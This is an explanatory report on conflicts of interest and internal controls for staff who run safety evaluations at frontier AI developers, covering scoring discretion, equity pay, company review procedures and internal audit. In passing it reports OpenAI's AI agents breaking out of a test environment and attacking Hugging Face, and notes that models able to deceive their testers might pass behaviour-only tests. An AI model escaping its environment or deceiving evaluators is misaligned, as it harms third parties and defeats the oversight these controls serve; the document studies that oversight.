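# Internal controls and conflict-of-interest rules for staff who run safety evaluations at AI developers

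## Who runs safety evaluations and where their interests conflict

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for danger before releasing them. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, or a dangerous tendency, or whether its safeguards work. Many evaluators, the people who design, run, score and report these tests, work for the company whose model they are testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results published with the model in July, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

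Safety evaluators' results can cost their company money. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that itself tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of the developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. A result above the threshold can delay a release, restrict it or halt further training. An evaluator's findings may therefore hurt her employer, and often her own savings too. This gives her a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that could bias her judgement, whether or not it does.

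### From test design to release decision

Anthropic's biological-weapons tests of Opus 5 involved discretion over what to test and where to set the bar. For two long virology tasks, which take a model through the work of acquiring and designing a virus, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable. It ran only automated tests, with no attacks on the model by human experts and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, on the grounds that Opus 5 was no more capable than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. That is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but it means that a judgement about the model's capability helped determine how thoroughly Anthropic tested it.

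Evaluators also choose the elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts used to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and METR warns that the gap can be large. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift scores a lot. On a task of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and eight attempts, but another team could have chosen four attempts or eighty.

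While the tests run, the evaluator decides which versions of the model to include, whether a crashed run counts as a failure, and when to stop. Anthropic, for example, tested several snapshots from training, as well as a version without the usual safeguards.

Evaluators also have discretion in scoring. Anthropic reported the highest score across the snapshots, which gave 0.802 and 0.872 on the virology tasks. The lower score exceeded the threshold by 0.002, and an average across snapshots could easily have fallen below it, so Anthropic's choice was the more cautious one. On the RNA task, the threshold applied to the model's mean performance. One attempt beat the best human participant on a newly added measure, but Anthropic had set no threshold for that measure. It had added new measures because they distinguished recent models better, and it kept its thresholds on the old ones. Keeping them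 there was safer, because evaluators who can change a threshold after seeing the scores can reach any conclusion they want.

In the write-up, the developer turns scores into a claim about risk. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model and stayed below the threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic relied on weaknesses it had observed in long tasks. Its main example was a small protein-design experiment in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 required designs, while two runs of Opus 5 delivered 17 and none. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. The conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic reached it through judgment rather than from a score. In September Anthropic (2026) raised its rating of alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its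 developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" for its newer models, citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents.

The release decision comes last, and an executive makes it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes this decision, according to METR.

Evaluators have a lot of latitude in choosing their methods, partly because the field is young. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations can lead assessors to design and analyze them inconsistently. When an evaluator picks a convenient method, it is usually one that a disinterested colleague might also have defended.

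METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the best-documented case of this. Anthropic had to judge whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so respondents could not distinguish between an impossible outcome and one that was almost as likely as not. Five people gave some other answer. Anthropic wrote to those five for clarification and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

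METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. It had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic staff chose the survey's framing, its coarse answers and the selective follow-up, and each of these could have made the model look less capable even if nobody acted in bad faith.

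### Interests of the evaluator

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial, because developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm risks losing huge sums by doing so. Anthropic's shares have had a public price since November 2026. The company sold them at $83, and they closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A holding worth $2 million at the offer price gained about $340,000 that day.

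Anthropic limits how staff can sell their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a written trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. An evaluator therefore cannot respond to an alarming result by selling the next day, but she still has a financial interest in the share price, and the rule may prolong that interest.

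Other interests are harder to put a figure on:

- Bonus and promotion. The manager who wants the model out on schedule may also write the evaluator's performance review.
- Loyalty. Colleagues she eats lunch with have spent months on the model.
- A future job. An in-house evaluator may hope to join the team that builds the models, and an outside one may hope for a post at the developer.
- Friendship with outside evaluators, who may be the people checking her work. The field is small, and Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes a substantial overlap between evaluation organisations and the AI safety policy community, which he thinks creates visible conflicts of interest.

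An evaluator's beliefs can also bias her judgment, in either direction. If she thinks the world is safer when her company leads the field, she has a reason to read a borderline result as reassuring, while an evaluator who thinks the models threaten human life has a reason to read it as alarming. Some staff hold the second view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, told a protest outside its headquarters that the technology was "threatening our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. His remark is not evidence about the quality of his work there. But a result that exaggerates danger is also wrong, and a rule on shareholdings would not prevent this kind of bias.

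There is a case for giving evaluators some stake in the company. In the replies to *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, one commenter, who still preferred cash, argued that an alarm is more believable from someone who loses money by raising it, and that staff will sooner listen to one of their own than to a member of a rival "AI safety" tribe. Another replied that a risk estimate should not carry more weight because the evaluator lost money by giving it. That reply is convincing when a rule fixed in advance determines what action follows from a score, but who raises a warning will matter when executives judge each one as it comes.

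### The employer's conflict

A developer would gain from a reassuring safety result even if it paid every evaluator in cash and hired only people with no friends in the industry. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and has to fund about $900 billion of commitments for computing power, according to Hindustan Times. Each of its seven co-founders is worth over $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity, but if nearly all of that wealth is Anthropic stock, a 5% fall in the share price would still cost each of them about $200 million on the part they keep.

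This conflict is the employer's, and no rule on staff removes it. Executives decide how many evaluators to hire, how many weeks they get, which risks they test and what happens to the results. They may also control what outsiders can publish. Anthropic held a general veto over publication of METR's review, but did not use it and redacted nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the benefits of outside evaluation, and specifically mentions the choice of which risks to test. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want outside evaluators to work inside developers with nearly the same access as employees.

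### Four kinds of control

Within the company, four kinds of control act on the evaluator's discretion.

Supervision means that a person with authority over the evaluator reviews her work and is accountable for it. For example, a team lead supervises an evaluator when the lead must approve her test plan before the first run.

Separation of duties means that no one person or team can both produce a result and approve it. Anthropic did this on the RNA task, perhaps for practical reasons. It ran the model and sent the outputs to its partner Dyno Therapeutics, which graded them against the rubric it had used for human candidates.

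Communication monitoring means keeping, searching or reviewing records of staff messages, calls and file access. If Anthropic had given a reviewer the full messages to the five survey respondents, the reviewer could have judged how much the messages pressured them instead of relying on summaries.

Reporting rules specify what staff must disclose, to whom, and what they may disclose without punishment. For example, a rule might require staff to tell a named officer when a manager asks them to rerun an evaluation after an unwelcome score.

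Limits on personal interests, such as Anthropic's trading plans or pay in cash, change what the evaluator stands to gain but not the steps of the evaluation.

In an invented example, a developer tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, using 40 tasks and a threshold of 20 solved. The model solves 17 tasks (42.5%) with one attempt at each and 23 (57.5%) with five. Extra attempts raise the score because a task that the model solves one time in ten has about a 41% chance of being solved at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). The evaluator who chooses how many attempts to count holds unvested shares worth $2 million, which she will receive only if she stays at the company. If news that the model crossed the threshold delays its release and the share price falls by 5%, her shares lose $100,000 in value.

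If nobody fixes beforehand how many attempts to count, an evaluator can bias the result without falsifying anything, by choosing between one attempt and five after seeing both numbers. She could justify either choice, since one attempt is reasonable if the threshold assumed one, and five is reasonable if a real attacker could try again.

| Step | What happens | Control that would act |
|---|---|---|
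| Design | The plan sets the threshold at 20 tasks but gives no number of attempts | Supervision: her team lead rejects the plan until it gives one |
| Elicitation and running | The model solves 17 tasks on one attempt and 23 on five | Separation of duties: a colleague runs the tests and stores every attempt where she cannot delete it |
| Scoring | She picks the one-attempt rule | Separation of duties: someone outside her team, who holds no shares, picks the rule without seeing the scores |
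| Write-up | She reports 17 and leaves out 23 | Reporting rules: the colleague who ran the tests must report the omission. Communication monitoring: a reviewer finds the messages in which the two discussed it |
| Release decision | An executive sees both numbers and treats the model as below the threshold | None of the four, since they bind the evaluator and not the executive |

In another case, she owns no shares but firmly believes the model is dangerous, so she picks five attempts, reports 23 and leaves out 17. The same controls apply at the same steps, but a ban on shareholdings would have had no effect.

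People who would accept that table still disagree about which rows matter most. Frontier developers rely mainly on accountable officers and internal review. A second group wants a separate internal team to check the evaluators, and a third wants rules like those for credit rating agencies and research analysts, where the employer can also profit from a favourable opinion. A fourth would put protection for evaluators who report concerns ahead of both measures, and a fifth would bring in evaluators from outside the company. These groups disagree about whether bias enters through the evaluators or through the executives who make decisions, whether conflict-of-interest rules change what raters report, and whether monitoring evaluators' communications protects the results or silences the staff.

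## The developers' approach: accountable officers and internal review

Most frontier developers check safety evaluations through their ordinary chain of command. Staff specialists test the model, colleagues criticize the results, a senior executive decides what to do about them, and directors oversee the executive. This approach relies mainly on supervision and does little to address what the people involved stand to gain.

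### Why developers want insiders to judge

Developers base their case for internal review on what their own staff know. A model changes from week to week during training, and in-house staff can test any snapshot, read the training logs and talk to the engineer who wrote the code. They also know which tests have stopped being useful. In October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a reasoned case that a model was well short of each capability threshold. Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and Anthropic's best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. A developer could add that an outsider who first sees the model a few weeks before release would do even worse than the board. That claim is less obvious,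 since directors are generalists and an outside evaluator may be a specialist.

Test scores also require interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, treats a model's performance in one round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities. Some of OpenAI's tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore makes what it calls a holistic judgment, which also draws on attempts by human experts to bring out dangerous behavior. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

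If the question depends on judgment, the developers want it decided by someone who can see all the evidence, has the power to stop a training run, and will be blamed for a mistake. A panel of evaluators might see the same evidence without having that power or taking the blame. But the need for judgment also supports the case made by the developers' critics, because a conflict of interest can do the most damage when nobody can check the answer against a number.

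Insiders can act faster, too. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models in training. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An outside body could hardly act that quickly unless its staff worked inside the company. The rule is also well designed because it calls for a pause when staff are in doubt, so nobody has to argue for one.

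### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company has revised it eight times since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic uses the report to set out its evidence, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

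The Anthropic procedure has four steps:

1. In-house subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Anthropic asks colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may revise the report in response.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
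4. These two executives promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, that appoints some of its directors.

Suppose that, under Anthropic's procedure, the evaluator in the hypothetical cyberattack test above reported 17 and left out 23. A colleague reading her draft could ask how many attempts she had allowed. The executives, the board and the Trust would receive that question with the report, so ignoring it would leave a record. But the colleague might not think to ask, because a draft that mentions only 17 gives little reason to suspect that there was another number. The policy does not require anyone to rerun the test or open the logs.

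The staff survey on Opus 4.6 that METR criticized may be an example of this weakness. If Anthropic followed the same steps for that report, either its internal reviewers missed the survey's flaws, or they noticed them and Anthropic published the section anyway. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal comments, so outsiders may never learn which happened.

#### When the board and the Trust must approve

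The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. A Risk Report needs their approval only when a major part of the case for going ahead is a marginal risk argument, which is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

For example, Anthropic might find that a new model could replace scarce expertise in weapons design, but that rivals already sold models that could do the same. It might then argue that withholding its own model would barely reduce the danger. The chief executive and the officer could not accept this argument on their own. The extra check makes sense here because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that its rivals have already created the danger. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether such an argument played a "major role". Presumably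 the same two executives do, at least initially.

The board also approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

#### The 200 readers

Anthropic must share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and because some information was too sensitive to share that widely.

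Any employee who has read the full text can object if the public version leaves out something important, and 200 informed colleagues are harder to mislead than five. But most of these employees presumably own shares in the company, and the policy does not specify who chooses them or require that any come from outside the teams that wrote the report.

#### The officer's duties

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and monitors whether the work gets enough resources. Staff can report possible breaches to the officer or choose another recipient. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

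Having one person who knows the policy this well has advantages, but the post combines roles that a stricter system would separate. If an evaluator and a product manager disagree about what a threshold means, the same person settles the question and approves the launch.

The officer matters most between Risk Reports, because Anthropic can release several models in that time. The company must publish a separate risk analysis if it judges a new model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. The policy sets out steps for internal criticism and notification for Risk Reports, but does not specify whether they also apply to these shorter analyses.

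#### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

There is some evidence that internal review catches mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts and counting the best. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them.

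Anthropic also concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests, which is plausible. However, Anthropic itself wrote the rule, broke it, judged how serious the lapses were and then relaxed the rule. It has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

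The policy has no rule on the personal interests of in-house evaluators, but it bars the outsiders who review Risk Reports, and their superiors, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. So Anthropic accepts that such interests could bias a person's view of the reports. It would struggle to apply the same rule to the staff who draft them, since it pays its employees partly in shares.

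### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the company's capability thresholds. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI (2025), the group also evaluates risk levels and the thresholds themselves, so it advises both on how to interpret the evidence and on how to respond to it. The company's leadership, ultimately the chief executive or someone he names, can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

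The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it now requires its strictest security for work on that model. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This practice makes it harder to exploit an ambiguous result, although somebody still has to decide which results are ambiguous.

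OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. A later reviewer can then check whether those reasons still hold. For example, if OpenAI accepted a risk because a model could not complete a certain kind of attack, and a customer then got it to complete one, the reviewer could ask why OpenAI was still selling the model.

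The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), chief executive Sam Altman was one of the directors leading it, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects. He left the committee that September. According to OpenAI, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later ones. It also sees any material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

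#### Which framework is in force

The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, but announced in August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for documenting safety before any frontier training run continues. The goal is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new *Preparedness Framework* between October 7 and November 9, so the 2025 version seems to remain in force, alongside the newer security rules.

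#### Who runs the evaluations

It is harder to establish who runs OpenAI's evaluations, because the company disputes a news report about them. Its Preparedness team used to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

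OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It gave the same statement to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, which published *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on August 18.

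In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters because the cyber lead and the self-improvement lead might each find a model slightly below their own threshold, and somebody has to notice that a model close to both thresholds is more worrying than a model close to only one. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this, but it is easier to overlook when no team has it as its job.

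A single strong leader would bring a different problem. In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, whose job included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The same person would have been responsible for both the tests and the standard for passing them. OpenAI still listed the post in its framework of May 2026, but the August statement mentioned only Jain and the unnamed research leaders.

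### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind separates some of its testing from the team that builds the model. According to Google's technical report on the first Gemini models (2023), the model's developers use development evaluations to improve it during training, while a group outside their team runs assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually at major milestones. The developers do not see the assurance test data and receive only high-level findings. Google's model cards for later Gemini models describe a similar arrangement.

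Suppose an assurance test contains 500 dangerous requests, and the model answers 50 of them. If the developers had the requests, they could train the model to refuse those 50, and it would get a perfect score while remaining almost as willing to answer other dangerous requests. If they learn only that the model is weak on chemistry, they have to improve how it handles chemistry in general. Withholding the prompts helps even when everyone is honest, because test questions can end up in training data by accident.

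This is the clearest separation of duties in the developers' published procedures. It protects the test from the people who built the model but not from the company, because the assurance group still works for Google and its members may own the same shares as the model's builders. For the most severe risks, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on internal councils. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which Google sets low enough to give early warning, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response.

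Microsoft, Meta and xAI also rely on their own managers, judging by the frameworks they published in 2025, which they may have revised since. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance receive the test results with a recommendation, and they or their delegates decide whether to release the model. Microsoft's framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. At Meta, a multidisciplinary group reviews the risk assessment where needed, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. xAI assigns responsibility for particular risks to "risk owners", but its framework gives less detail on how the company decides whether to release a model.

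| Developer | Who designs the tests | Who runs them | Who reviews the results | Who decides | Published rule on in-house evaluators' personal interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house subject experts | Mostly the same experts | Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk is central | None in the safety policy; limits on selling shares apply to staff generally |
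| OpenAI | Research leads for each risk, under the head of safety | The same leads and their staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he names, with oversight by a board committee | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Model team for development tests; separate group for assurance tests | The same division | Internal safety councils | Councils approve the response to an alert threshold | None found |
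| Microsoft | In-house staff, with outside experts where appropriate | The same | Executives responsible for AI governance | The same executives or their delegates | None found |
| Meta | In-house staff, with outside experts where appropriate | The same | Multidisciplinary group, where needed | Leadership team | None found |
| xAI | In-house staff | In-house staff | Risk owners answer for particular risks | Not specified in detail | None found |

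The last column covers the companies' safety frameworks, and some companies may have unpublished internal rules. Large companies also tend to have a general code of conduct that deals with conflicts of interest, but these codes usually exist to protect the company from its staff, for example by stopping a purchasing manager from hiring her brother's firm. An evaluator's conflict comes largely from owning her employer's shares, and most companies see that as good because it gives staff a reason to want the company to succeed.

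### Executives who also answer for revenue

The main objection to this approach is that the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also one of its billionaire co-founders. Even if evaluators do their jobs perfectly, their results go to someone with a commercial interest in launching the product. Anthropic partly concedes the point. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals because it hopes that public commitments will force it to do work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

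In November 2026 California made a similar objection in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

The developers can reply that they give up money for safety. OpenAI says that securing its research environments after the July attack brought "great cost and delays". It estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, which is a substantial expense for a company competing on speed. But both claims are OpenAI's own, and it took these measures after a public attack, when doing nothing would also have been expensive. The measures are therefore weaker evidence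 of what an executive would do with a borderline test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

Executives also have a commercial reason to avoid disasters, because a serious accident could ruin the company. This should make them careful about harms that customers, courts or journalists would quickly trace to the company. This motive is less reliable when avoiding a small chance of catastrophe several years from now means a certain loss of sales this quarter, especially if a rival's model might cause the same catastrophe anyway.

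Anthropic's strongest reply is that a release decision depends on more than the test results. If one developer pauses while others with weaker safeguards continue, the world may end up less safe, and an expert on virology tests has no special insight into predicting this. Somebody has to weigh the risk against the benefits and the behavior of competitors, and it is reasonable to give that job to the person who runs the company.

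This justifies letting executives decide how much risk to accept, but Anthropic's policy also lets them decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Adequacy depends on the quality of the evidence, and an executive who wants to launch has an obvious reason to accept weak evidence. A developer could have someone else on its staff, with the same access and expertise, judge the assessment and still leave the release decision to the chief executive.

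## The case for a separate internal team that checks the evaluators

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should have one too. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked through the practical choices involved in setting one up.

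Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risk mainly from the executives, who may tell the board what it wants to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and a head of internal audit assesses how reliable that estimate is. In the invented 40-task cyberattack test, the risk officer would report that the model solved 17 tasks and stayed under the threshold of 20. The head of audit would add that nobody had fixed the number of attempts before the scores came in.

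### Why evaluators and outsiders are not enough

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations may mislead it. The developer may never test for some capability. Results from a test environment may not hold in the real world. The people who test a model during training often also build it, and they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. And most tests measure only behavior, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

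He thinks auditors could help with all four, for instance by comparing the developer's list of tests with those of its rivals, or by sitting in on discussions of results and challenging overly optimistic interpretations. But the gap between tests and the real world and deception by models are research problems, which auditors would be no better able to solve than the evaluators. The case for auditors is stronger when the problem is which tests staff chose and how they interpreted the results.

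Outside evaluators have no stake in the launch, but they see less than internal staff can. According to Gomez and colleagues, they mostly test particular capabilities, and there is little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Even a careful outsider may have to take the company's word. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than on the underlying sensitive evidence. An auditor on Anthropic's staff could also have read the follow-up messages from the Opus 4.6 survey, which METR saw only in summary.

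Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. This is only mild support, because the studies concern ordinary companies and a well-run company may be more likely to pay for good auditors.

### The three lines and the auditor's independence

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, divides a company's risk management into three lines. The first line makes and sells the product and has the main responsibility for its risks. The second line supplies expertise on risk, monitors the staff who make the product, and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks everyone else and takes no part in running the business.

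At a frontier developer, the engineers who train a model are in the first line, and evaluators who work apart from them, such as Google DeepMind's assurance group, are in the second. Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and a company might have one under another name. Microsoft's 2025 safety framework mentions internal audit.

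The institute's standards protect auditors from the people they check by having the board, not management, authorize the appointment and removal of the head of audit. The standards also bar auditors from checking any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, on the presumption that they lack objectivity about it. For example, an evaluator who runs cyberattack tests until the end of December and then joins the audit team can audit her former colleagues' virology tests in January, but she must wait a year to audit the cyberattack tests.

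That rule would have a serious drawback for AI developers. Gomez and colleagues, who also want a cooling-off period for auditors who come from safety teams, cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three releases would go by before a new auditor could look at the tests she understands best.

The 12-month rule covers her past work but not her shares. An auditor who holds $2 million of company stock has the same reason as the evaluator to prefer 17 over 23. Gomez and colleagues say a company should insulate an in-house audit team from incentives tied to developing or deploying models, which seems to mean paying auditors in cash.

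### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. Model audits check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should, system audits check whether access controls, logs and incident response work, and governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. Model audits show the danger most directly, but they require scarce experts, may delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer because they rely on interviews and documents, but a company's documents can look sound when its practices are not. When hackers breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, it had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched a known vulnerability.

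Checking evaluators takes both auditing skill and specialist knowledge. Any competent auditor can establish whether someone wrote down the scoring rule before the test, but judging whether five attempts are enough requires a specialist.

An in-house audit team knows the systems and keeps confidential information inside the company, but outsiders may say the company is checking its own work. An outside firm is quick to hire and looks more independent, but it may also sell consulting to the same client, and it needs access to the client's most sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is for an employee to head the function and bring in outside specialists for particular audits. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

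One supposed advantage of the mixed model is that only the head of audit needs to see the most sensitive material, while the specialists work from her validated answers. This improves security, but it puts the specialists in much the same position as METR was.

Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, which at a frontier developer could mean examining one release in three. Quarterly audits are rare even in risky industries, and they would take staff away from safety work to answer auditors' questions. An unscheduled review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. The remaining option is continuous auditing, in which software checks records as staff create them. It is expensive to set up but suits this problem well, because the software could flag any test whose scoring rule changed after the first run.

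Auditors might have access only to policies and organization charts, or also to internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, or to everything, including logs and code. More access improves the audit but raises the risk of a leak. Developers can limit that risk by giving auditors access for a fixed time or having them read sensitive material in a secure environment. For evaluations, there is no good substitute for the logs. An auditor who had only the policies and the final report of the 40-task test would find nothing wrong with the reported figure of 17.

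### What an auditor would check in the 40-task test

The test calls for five attempts at each of 40 tasks, so it should produce 200 in total. The test and the entries in the last column below are invented.

| Question | Records to examine | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone fix the scoring rule beforehand? | The dated test plan and its edit history | The plan gave no number of attempts, and the evaluator chose one after seeing both scores |
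| Did she discard any runs? | Run logs, compared with the bill for computing power | The model began 212 attempts, but the results file contains 200 |
| Did she rerun the whole test? | Start times and settings of every run | She ran the test three times and reported one |
| What changed before publication? | Version history of the report | Monday's draft gives 17 and 23, and Thursday's gives only 17 |

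Even a few discarded runs can change the result. A crash is a legitimate reason to repeat an attempt, but someone has to decide what counts as a crash. If three of the 12 missing attempts were successful first attempts, and the model failed when it tried again, restoring them would raise the one-attempt score from 17 to the threshold of 20.

Reruns are worse, because chance alone can produce a low score. In a simplified case where a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks on one attempt, it would solve 20 on average but score 17 or lower about 21% of the time. An evaluator who ran the test three times would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one such score to report. Real scores would vary less, since models solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Nobody who reads only the published score can tell whether it came from the first run or was the lowest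 of three.

The auditor would tell the board that 17 was not reliable evidence that the model was below the threshold, without deciding whether one attempt or five was correct. The executives would then have to explain why they were going ahead or order a new test under a fixed rule.

### Who has adopted the idea

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has four layers:

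1. internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the other three

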